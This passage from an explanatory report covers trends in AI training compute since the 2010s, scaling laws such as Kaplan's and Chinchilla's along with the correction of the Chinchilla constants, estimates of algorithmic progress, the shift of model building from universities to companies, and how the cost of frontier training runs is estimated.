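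Its tentative explanation is a "compute overhang". In the early 2010s, researchers ran experiments that were small compared with the hardware they could have used. Once they saw that bigger networks worked better, they could expand quickly by using more of the GPUs already available. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed dedicated clusters and better chips, and growth slowed to the pace at which companies could build or buy them. That threshold is plausible because, at 30% utilisation, 10²² FLOP takes about 100 V100s running for a month, and a university department could hardly borrow that many from other projects. A run the size of GPT-3 would need over 3,000 for the same time.

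### Testing the trends on later models

The 2022 paper's large-scale trend, in which training compute doubled every 10.7 months, did not continue. At that rate, compute would have risen from 6 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022 to 1.4 × 10²⁴ by March 2023. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 15 times as much. The comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-4 was the largest model and the trend line runs through the middle of the group, but in early 2022 the largest model was less than twice as high as the line.

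A faster rate works much better. Epoch AI started from GPT-3 in May 2020 and extrapolated at four- and fivefold a year:

| Model | Extrapolation at 4× a year | Extrapolation at 5× a year | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The analysts made this check in hindsight, since they knew both models when they chose the growth rates. Using only the data available before GPT-3, they would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, and their forecasts for GPT-4 would have ranged from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The true value lies inside that range, but a tenfold range is of limited use for planning a data centre.

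Individual companies increased the computing power used to train their top models at similar rates. OpenAI's grew about fivefold a year between 2017 and 2024, Google DeepMind's grew at about the same rate from 2012, and Meta's grew sevenfold a year from 2015. The uncertainty intervals are wide, running from three- to tenfold for OpenAI, so the difference between the companies may not be real.

### How language models caught up

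The largest early models of the large-scale era were built to play games. Language models started with much less compute, but the amount they used grew much faster. Among notable language models, compute grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024, about twice the rate for notable models overall.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites *New York Times* figures for the compute used by OpenAI's GPT models: 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10¹⁹) for GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10²⁷) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Compute therefore grew 50-million-fold in eight years, and more than half of that growth, in orders of magnitude, came in the first two. GPT-3 used about 17,000 times as much compute as GPT-1, and GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3.

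Epoch AI finds the same pattern in the ten largest language models at any given time. Growth in their training compute slowed in about June 2020, a month after GPT-3 appeared, though the uncertainty interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. After the slowdown, compute grew about fivefold a year. A trend line with a sudden jump in compute instead of a change in growth rate fits the data equally well and gives growth of nearly sevenfold a year.

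In Epoch AI's interpretation, language models had been catching up with the largest systems in other fields. A company that already ran clusters for game-playing or translation could move a language model onto them and increase its compute a hundredfold without building anything new. Once language models were the largest systems in the world, they could grow only as fast as companies built bigger clusters. The overhang argument is more convincing when applied to this one field, because the largest systems elsewhere set a visible limit on how far language models could catch up. GPT-3 also made the distinction between large and ordinary models less useful, because from then on most of the largest models were of the same type and many companies were training them.

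### The frontier in late 2026

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. Based on the trend among the top five models, training compute has increased by a factor of about 10,000 over the whole period.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, now has the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimates, in figures published by Our World in Data, that it used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). That is nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, the previous record holder. It is about 45 times what the 2022 paper's large-scale trend would predict for that month, and 12 times what the fastest growth rate in that trend's interval would predict.

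But the record has grown more slowly than fivefold a year. It rose about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, and about threefold a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. This is partly because GPT-3 was exceptionally large for 2020, so a trend through the top five models starts well below it and rises faster.

The estimates are also too uncertain to show whether growth in the record has really slowed. If the figure for GPT-6 Astra were wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, growth since GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 1.5-fold to 5.7-fold a year. Our World in Data notes that about half of Epoch AI's 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven largest known runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, partly because rivals' models are missing.

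Anthropic rarely discusses the compute used to train its models, but in December 2026 its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people tend to overestimate it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. That limit is about a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the initial one. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

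If the statement is accurate, the companies with the best models do not always have the largest training runs. It also suggests that estimates for undisclosed models, especially estimates based on test scores, could be too high.

### From universities to companies

An ordinary research grant could have paid for a training run that cost a thousand times as much as AlexNet's. GPT-3's estimated cost was several hundred times higher than that, excluding staff and failed runs.

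Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in a 2023 *Science* article, *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. About 70% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Because companies gained researchers as well as computing power, it is hard to say how much of the shift to industry is due to compute alone.

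In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that purely academic teams had become rarer in research that needs a lot of compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Many academics had turned to studying or adapting models that companies had already trained. The paper's main concern is that if universities cannot build such models, fewer independent researchers will know enough about them to check the companies' claims.

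By 2025 companies had almost entirely replaced universities as the developers of notable models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, attributes 93 of that year's 102 notable models to companies, two to universities and five to collaborations between companies and universities. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together produced 45, or 44% of the total. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 models and released it as open source for four.

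These shares exaggerate the change somewhat, because a model can qualify as notable if it costs more than $1 million to train, which few university projects do. A model can also qualify by collecting many citations, but that takes years, so some academic work from 2025 may join the list later. Universities still produced many notable models during the large-scale era. Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University had 26 each and Carnegie Mellon had 25, compared with 193 for Google.

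## Scaling laws: how the return on more compute became predictable

By 2020 a single large training run could cost millions of dollars, too much to repeat if the result was disappointing. Companies were willing to pay partly because researchers had learned to forecast the result. A model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and training compute grow, so researchers can use a series of cheap runs to estimate how well an expensive one will do. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law.

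### Measuring the curve

Most scaling laws are power laws:

error = k × scale^(−b)

When error follows a power law, proportional to scale^(−b), every doubling of scale multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). On a plot with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −b. Researchers train a range of small models, check that their errors lie on a line, and extend the line to estimate the error of a larger model before deciding whether to pay for it.

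Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad set of such measurements, using about 50 years of GPU time at the Chinese internet company Baidu. They cut each training set into subsets, each roughly twice as large as the one before. For each subset they searched for the model size with the lowest error on examples held back from training, and plotted that error against the amount of data. The exponents differed greatly between tasks:

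| Task and measure | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, top-5 error | 0.488 | 4× |
| Image classification, top-1 error | 0.309 | 9× |
| Speech recognition, character error | 0.299 | 10× |
| Translation, word-piece error | 0.128 | 225× |
| Language model, by character, loss | 0.094 | about 1,600× |
| Language model, by word, loss | 0.066 | about 39,000× |

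Theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so most of these returns were much worse than expected, but they were steady. Two different designs of word-based language model had almost the same exponent, and other improvements to a model lowered its line without making it steeper. When results on the largest subsets rose above the line, Hestness and colleagues suspected poor training settings, and retuning usually closed much of the gap. They suggested using the curves to estimate how much computing a target accuracy would require.

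Later work on language models relies on the measure in the last two rows, the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p were always one half, the loss would be 0.69. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero.

### OpenAI's formulas

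In January 2020, four months before OpenAI presented GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the method to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They fitted one power law for each possible bottleneck, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

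L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050

The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Developers could therefore focus on how much compute to buy rather than on the network's shape.

At GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the compute formula gives a loss of about 1.76. At a hundredth of that compute, it gives 2.22. The hundredfold increase therefore raises the typical probability for the correct token, e^(−loss), from 11% to 17%. Anyone with the formula could calculate this before buying any computing time. They could also see that progress would be expensive, since ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

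Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide compute between a larger model and more text, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text.

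"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that its formulas could not all hold forever. If training data grows much more slowly than compute, as the paper recommended, the compute formula eventually predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. The paper estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it the same year.

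### Gopher and Chinchilla

Between 2020 and early 2022, developers increased the size of the largest language models that used all their parameters on every token from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a poor use of compute.

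The DeepMind team trained over 400 models and estimated the best division of compute between model size and training text in three ways. The easiest to picture uses nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget, the team trained models of many sizes, giving smaller ones more text so that every run used the same compute. The smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text, so loss was lowest at a size in between. The team then fitted a line through the nine best sizes and extended it to the budget of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The largest of the test runs used about half a percent of Gopher's compute.

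By this method, the best model size grows as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51. A developer with more compute should therefore increase both by about the same factor.

The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from technical choices. Training programs normally reduce the size of their adjustments toward the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, so measurements taken partway through came before the adjustments had shrunk and understated the benefit of short training. Their parameter counts also excluded the tables that convert tokens to numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to this choice, combined with the small size of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained. The token table holds about half of the parameters in a transformer with 8 layers, 512 numbers per token and a vocabulary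 of 50,000, but less than 1% of those in GPT-3.

For their third method, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data.

To test their advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. The two runs took similar compute:

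Gopher: 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP

Chinchilla: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

The published constants for the formula were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and refitted the formula. Their constants fitted the data far better. One of the DeepMind team's lead authors confirmed that the team had averaged the fitting errors instead of adding them, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The mistake also explains why the team reported an oddly narrow range for one exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

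| Constant | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Putting the two models into the formula gives these losses, with small differences in the sums due to rounding:

| Constants and model | Floor | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Gopher | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
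| Original, Chinchilla | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Corrected, Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Corrected, Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Chinchilla's loss is lower than Gopher's with both the original and corrected values, but the correction nearly halves the gap, from 0.046 to 0.026. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty. Since the corrected α and β are close, the two penalties should be close too. In the corrected rows, Chinchilla's penalties nearly match, while Gopher's data penalty is more than twice its size penalty because it was trained on too little data for its size. To match Chinchilla's loss, DeepMind would have had to train Gopher on about 540 billion tokens, using about 50% more compute than Chinchilla took.

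The correction does not change the practical advice. For Gopher's compute budget, the original constants give a best size of about 40 billion parameters, well below the size of Chinchilla, the model the team built. The corrected constants give about 72 billion, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, with close to 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and confirmed its guidance.

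### GPT-3 and the value of a lower loss

A difference of only 0.026 in loss accompanied a 7.6-point difference on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, where Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. DeepMind could have used the formula to predict the lower loss, but not the size of the gain on MMLU, or that Chinchilla would do worse than Gopher in four subjects, including formal logic and econometrics.

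GPT-3 had already shown that a lower loss could lead to a product. To predict text well, a model has to learn whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, facts and the way answers follow questions. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% after seeing five sample questions in its prompt, compared with 25% for guessing and 34.5% for the average human rater. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 not only on a technical metric but also in the quality of its text, which seemed to capture concepts that the smaller model had missed. A customer could now describe a task in words instead of collecting examples and training a separate model. From June 2020 OpenAI let outside developers send text to GPT-3 over the internet, and soon began charging by the token.

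OpenAI could forecast GPT-3's loss but had much less evidence for predicting how useful the model would be. Kaplan and colleagues had written that it was still important to find out whether a lower loss would improve results on language tasks.

Later work shows that performance on specific tasks often improves as the loss falls, but irregularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task scores closely followed the predicted linear trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Part of the irregularity arises because some problems require many correct steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem 11% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 95% per step raises that figure to 60%, so steady progress on the steps looks like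 a sudden new ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that choosing measures carefully removes some of this irregularity, but not all. The loss is a more dependable guide to general capability as long as the training data stays the same.

Profit depends on things the formulas leave out, such as what customers will pay, what competitors charge and what it costs to run the model. At two operations per parameter per token, running Gopher on a trillion tokens would take 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about as much as training it, while Chinchilla would need a quarter of that. A company that expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026) write in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* that, for this reason, leading models now get up to 100 times the compute-optimal amount of training.

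### How much came from better methods

Better methods can also lower the loss without more compute. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute than in 2012.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly better methods reduce the compute language models need. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, adding a factor that lets each parameter and token count for more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. By their extrapolation, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute from 2014 to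 2023, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Measured logarithmically, the growth in actual compute therefore contributed 58% of the combined gain.

The researchers also calculated how much each factor reduced the prediction error, averaging over every order in which the factors could be added. Scale, meaning larger models and more data, accounts for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3. Across their comparisons, its share ranged from 60% to 95%. They caution that no pair of models in their data shows an efficiency gain close to 22,000-fold.

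In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for those gains in experiments. They replaced the improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, including the switch from the LSTM (an older network that reads text one token at a time), they reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

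The researchers then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute grew, so its advantage over the LSTM increased from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Suppose the loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one, where b is larger. The amount of compute the new method saves is then

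gain ∝ C^(b/a − 1)

This gain increases with every larger run, even if nobody invents anything. Extended to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the results of Gundlach and colleagues imply a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | Yes |
| Kaplan's division of the budget to Hoffmann's | 3.7× | Yes |
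| All other improvements counted | 2.6× | Mostly no |

The two changes whose gains grow with scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the whole decade of algorithmic progress may amount to only a 20-fold gain, less than Moore's law would give over the same period.

These figures depend heavily on extrapolation. In Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. Few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that a new design can steepen the curve appears to contradict Hestness and colleagues, but they compared only older designs, not the transformer.

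### Why the two are hard to separate

Newer models used both more compute and better methods, and the laboratories with the most compute often had the best methods. A statistical fit can therefore easily credit compute with gains that came from methods, or the reverse. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that Ho's estimate of yearly progress could be as much as nine times too high for this reason. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

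If the gain from a method grows with compute, there is also no single correct way to divide progress between compute and better methods, because accurate measurements can differ depending on the model used as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern transformers trained with steadily more compute. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

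*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a deliberately extreme model. Researchers usually assume

capability = A × T

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods, which they calculate by dividing capability by compute. Suppose that the true relationship is

capability = min(A, T) × T

so that methods help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. While T is smaller than A, capability equals T². Someone using the first formula would then conclude that methods were improving exactly as fast as compute, although they had not changed. The same paper suggests that influence may also run the other way. Researchers who expected ever more compute had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale, and might have found different ones if compute had stayed scarce.

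Estimates like Ho's also count better training text as algorithmic progress, although it is neither more compute nor a better algorithm. Patel and Han separated the effects of text and model design by training combinations of seven model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. They measured this with ten fairly easy tests because losses on different texts are not comparable. The result may not apply to the largest models, which have the capacity to learn from messier text. Patel and Han also think efficiency is the wrong measure for much of the work on models, because the main value of that work was to keep very large training runs from breaking down.

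Ho's review estimates current progress from methods and data at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. That range is too wide to tell whether methods or compute now contribute more.

### The bitter lesson and its critics

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that 70 years of AI research had taught that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems because it helps within a typical project. Over a longer period, computation gets much cheaper, and the methods that can use more of it overtake the rest. This had happened in the ImageNet contest, where networks trained on graphics cards overtook hand-designed image features.

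Sutton's claim is about which methods win, so it is consistent with evidence that methods matter. Gundlach and colleagues' results support it, because the transformer's advantage comes mostly from making better use of additional compute.

The most serious objection to relying on scale is the price. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Neil Thompson and colleagues, argued that the demand for computing power was growing so fast that it would soon constrain many applications and force researchers toward more efficient methods. The leading companies did not hit that limit soon, because they kept raising their budgets. But the underlying arithmetic was right. With the corrected Hoffmann constants, the best achievable loss is 1.97 at Chinchilla's compute and 1.86 at the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra, a 6% reduction for 1,600 times the compute. The extrapolation goes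 far beyond the data, and the Gopher comparison shows that small differences in loss can matter a great deal. Still, anyone who relied on scale alone would pay far more for each further improvement.

The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker takes the objection further. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in her later essay *On the slow death of scaling*, she argued that it is not. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her examples include Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She finds that this is a systematic trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard.

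These examples are stronger evidence against the importance of model size than against the importance of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth as much compute as Falcon, though it was about a twentieth of the size. That is still a substantial saving, but the examples partly repeat Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that developers had been making models too large for their data.

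Ho's review supports Hooker more directly. Ho notes that capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. The relatively small training runs that Anthropic reports for most of its 2026 models also fit Hooker's view.

On balance, the evidence supports Sutton's view of which methods last, but also his critics' view that compute alone is not enough. Large models would have been far worse without the transformer and better text. The transformer itself would have been a modest improvement if it had not been used in large training runs. The supply of text may be a harder constraint than compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of GPT-6 Astra's size would need about 56 trillion tokens, nearly 190 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested were selected from the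 same web crawl, which better filtering cannot enlarge.

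## What makes up the growth since 2016, and what a training run costs

A developer can increase the compute in a training run by using more chips, using faster chips or training for longer. Twice as many chips cost twice as much to buy, but a run that lasts twice as long can use the same chips. A faster chip saves money only if its price has risen by less than its speed.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

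Epoch AI fitted a separate exponential trend to each factor for frontier models released since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The factors multiply, so the shares come from logarithms. For the number of chips:

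ln 1.69 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41) ≈ 0.41

The increase in the number of chips probably contributed most to the growth, though the intervals for chip count and run length overlap. When only the five largest models at any time are counted, rather than the ten largest, the share due to chip count rises to 48%.

The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the growth of about 4.2-fold a year in training compute for these models. Each rate is based on a different set of models because developers often disclose only one or two of the factors. For models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation may be a small fourth factor. It rose about 10% a year among the 22 models with an estimate, which would account for 7% of the growth in compute (interval 0% to 12%).

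The trends for chip count and chip speed multiply to 2.4-fold growth a year, close to the 2.5-fold annual growth Epoch AI found in the performance of the leading AI supercomputers since 2019. GPT-3's original training run took two weeks, but it would take less than two hours on xAI's Colossus. The largest systems have more than 100,000 chips and hardware worth billions of dollars, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers over 500 machines.

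### The limit on run length

Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute, but they cannot keep contributing that much for long. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that very long runs are outperformed by runs that start later, because the later ones can use better chips and methods.

Suppose a model has to be ready at time T and its training starts at time S. If progress makes a month of training more productive at a continuous rate of g per year, and the developer is stuck with whatever was available at the start, then

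effective compute ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)

An earlier start makes the run longer but each month of it less productive. The product is highest when

T − S = 1 ÷ g

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post that disputes the argument, derives the same formula and puts g at 0.281 for hardware alone. The best length would then be about three and a half years, far longer than any developer has considered. With progress in algorithms as well as hardware, *The longest training run* gave a limit of 1.22 years. Including growing budgets reduced the limit to two and a half months, because a developer who waits can also afford more chips.

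A later update, Epoch AI's *Frontier LLM training runs can't get much longer*, assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold:

1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

The update leaves out growing budgets because developers can add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Its interval for the best run length is 6 to 14 months. The result depends mostly on algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. The best length would be under five months if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the central estimate in Ho's review, and about a year if they improve twofold. The model also assumes that a developer cannot adopt better methods partway through a run. If some improvements can be added midway, longer runs make more sense.

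Training runs for the five largest language models at any time have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, Epoch AI expects them to reach the limit on length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in compute would then slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, if nothing else changed.

Developers could make up the difference with more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run across several clusters, but this would require more capital. Longer runs get more computation from chips a company already has. To have the same effect, the number of chips would have to grow 1.4 times faster each year, which would be difficult for a company already buying as many as it can.

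### What a dollar of chips buys

From 2023 to 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter, the analysts divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers spent on them. They multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in its number format, so doubling the speed by halving the length of the numbers does not count as an improvement.

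Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A longer comparison gives the same rate as the three-year average, which could easily have been untypical because it includes that switch. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore improved 37-fold, or about 49% a year over nine years.

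Other estimates are lower. Rahman (2024) estimates that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. Another estimate is 38%, but it is for 32-bit arithmetic and so leaves out gains from shorter number formats.

The 49% covers only the chips, not the servers and networks around them, and it is based on peak speeds that no training run reaches. It also depends on the buyer. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 5.9 times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, while a dollar spent on a GB300 bought 2.3 times as much. Much of Google's advantage comes from paying close to production cost, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

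If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49) for compute to grow fivefold. That is close to the 3.5-fold growth in training costs that Epoch AI reports. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in compute, and better chips account for the rest. Using Rahman's figure of 30% for the yearly improvement in performance per dollar, spending would have to grow 3.8-fold.

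But *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed study of training costs, found that these costs grew only 2.4-fold a year. For compute to grow fivefold a year while costs grew at that rate, performance per dollar would have to more than double every year, much faster than any of these estimates.

### How to put a price on a run

Cottier and colleagues started with 276 models from October 2015 to the end of 2023, kept only the frontier models, and could estimate a cost for 41 of those. For each, they looked up the price of its chips, then multiplied by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network connecting the servers.

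Chips can do other work after a training run, so the researchers charged each run only for the value its hardware lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28%:

value at start = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

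There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32. Electricity is a separate item:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power used × data centre overhead × chip-hours

The researchers assumed that GPUs draw 75% of their rated power on average and Google's TPUs 43%. They added 10% for cooling and power distribution in the biggest companies' data centres and 25% elsewhere.

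Take an invented run on 10,000 chips that cost $20,000 each. It starts a year after the chip's release and lasts 90 days.

Value per chip at start: $20,000 ÷ 10^0.14 ≈ $14,500

Chip-hours: 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million

Amortised cost: $14,500 × (21.6 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $11.5 million

The chips cost $200 million to buy, about 17 times the amortised cost. They lost $55 million in value before the run began and are worth about $133 million after it ends. Including networking would bring the amortised cost to about $14 million. If each chip accounts for 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run uses 28 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which costs another $2.2 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

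As a check, Cottier and colleagues multiplied each model's chip-hours by the price of renting the same chips from a cloud provider. They used prices for three-year commitments, because the quotes they requested showed that customers can pay well below the list price. The resulting costs were about twice the amortised ones on average, but grew at nearly the same rate. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented run would cost $43 million. The researchers prefer the amortised figures for individual models because most leading developers own their chips or have private deals.

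Only two models had both a known cost and known hardware to test the estimates against. BLOOM, an open language model, cost about $1.2 million, inferred from the research grant and the final run's share of the project's energy. The amortised estimate was $0.8 million to $0.9 million and the rental estimate about $2 million. Meta's OPT-175B cost $1.98 million, inferred from the engineers' logbook. That is nearly three times the amortised estimate of $700,000 and a third more than the rental estimate of $1.5 million. The amortised estimate was too low both times, but two models are weak evidence about the other 39, and Meta's hourly rate may have been approximate.

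The cost of training Google's models is even harder to estimate, because for years Google did not sell its TPUs, so they had no market price. For the fourth version, the researchers estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of $12,100 for a GPU of equal performance, and used the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200. This helps explain why Gemini Ultra, at $30 million, appears cheaper than GPT-4, at $40 million, although it used more than twice as much compute. The researchers consider their amortised estimates accurate to within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs and five for those trained on TPUs.

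### Why figures for one model differ twentyfold

GPT-4 has at least five published prices:

| What the figure covers | Cost of GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Value lost by the hardware in the final run, plus energy | $40 million |
| Value lost by the hardware over the whole of development | $90 million |
| Statement by OpenAI's chief executive, coverage unclear | more than $100 million |
| Estimate based on the company's total spending | $500 million |
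| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million |

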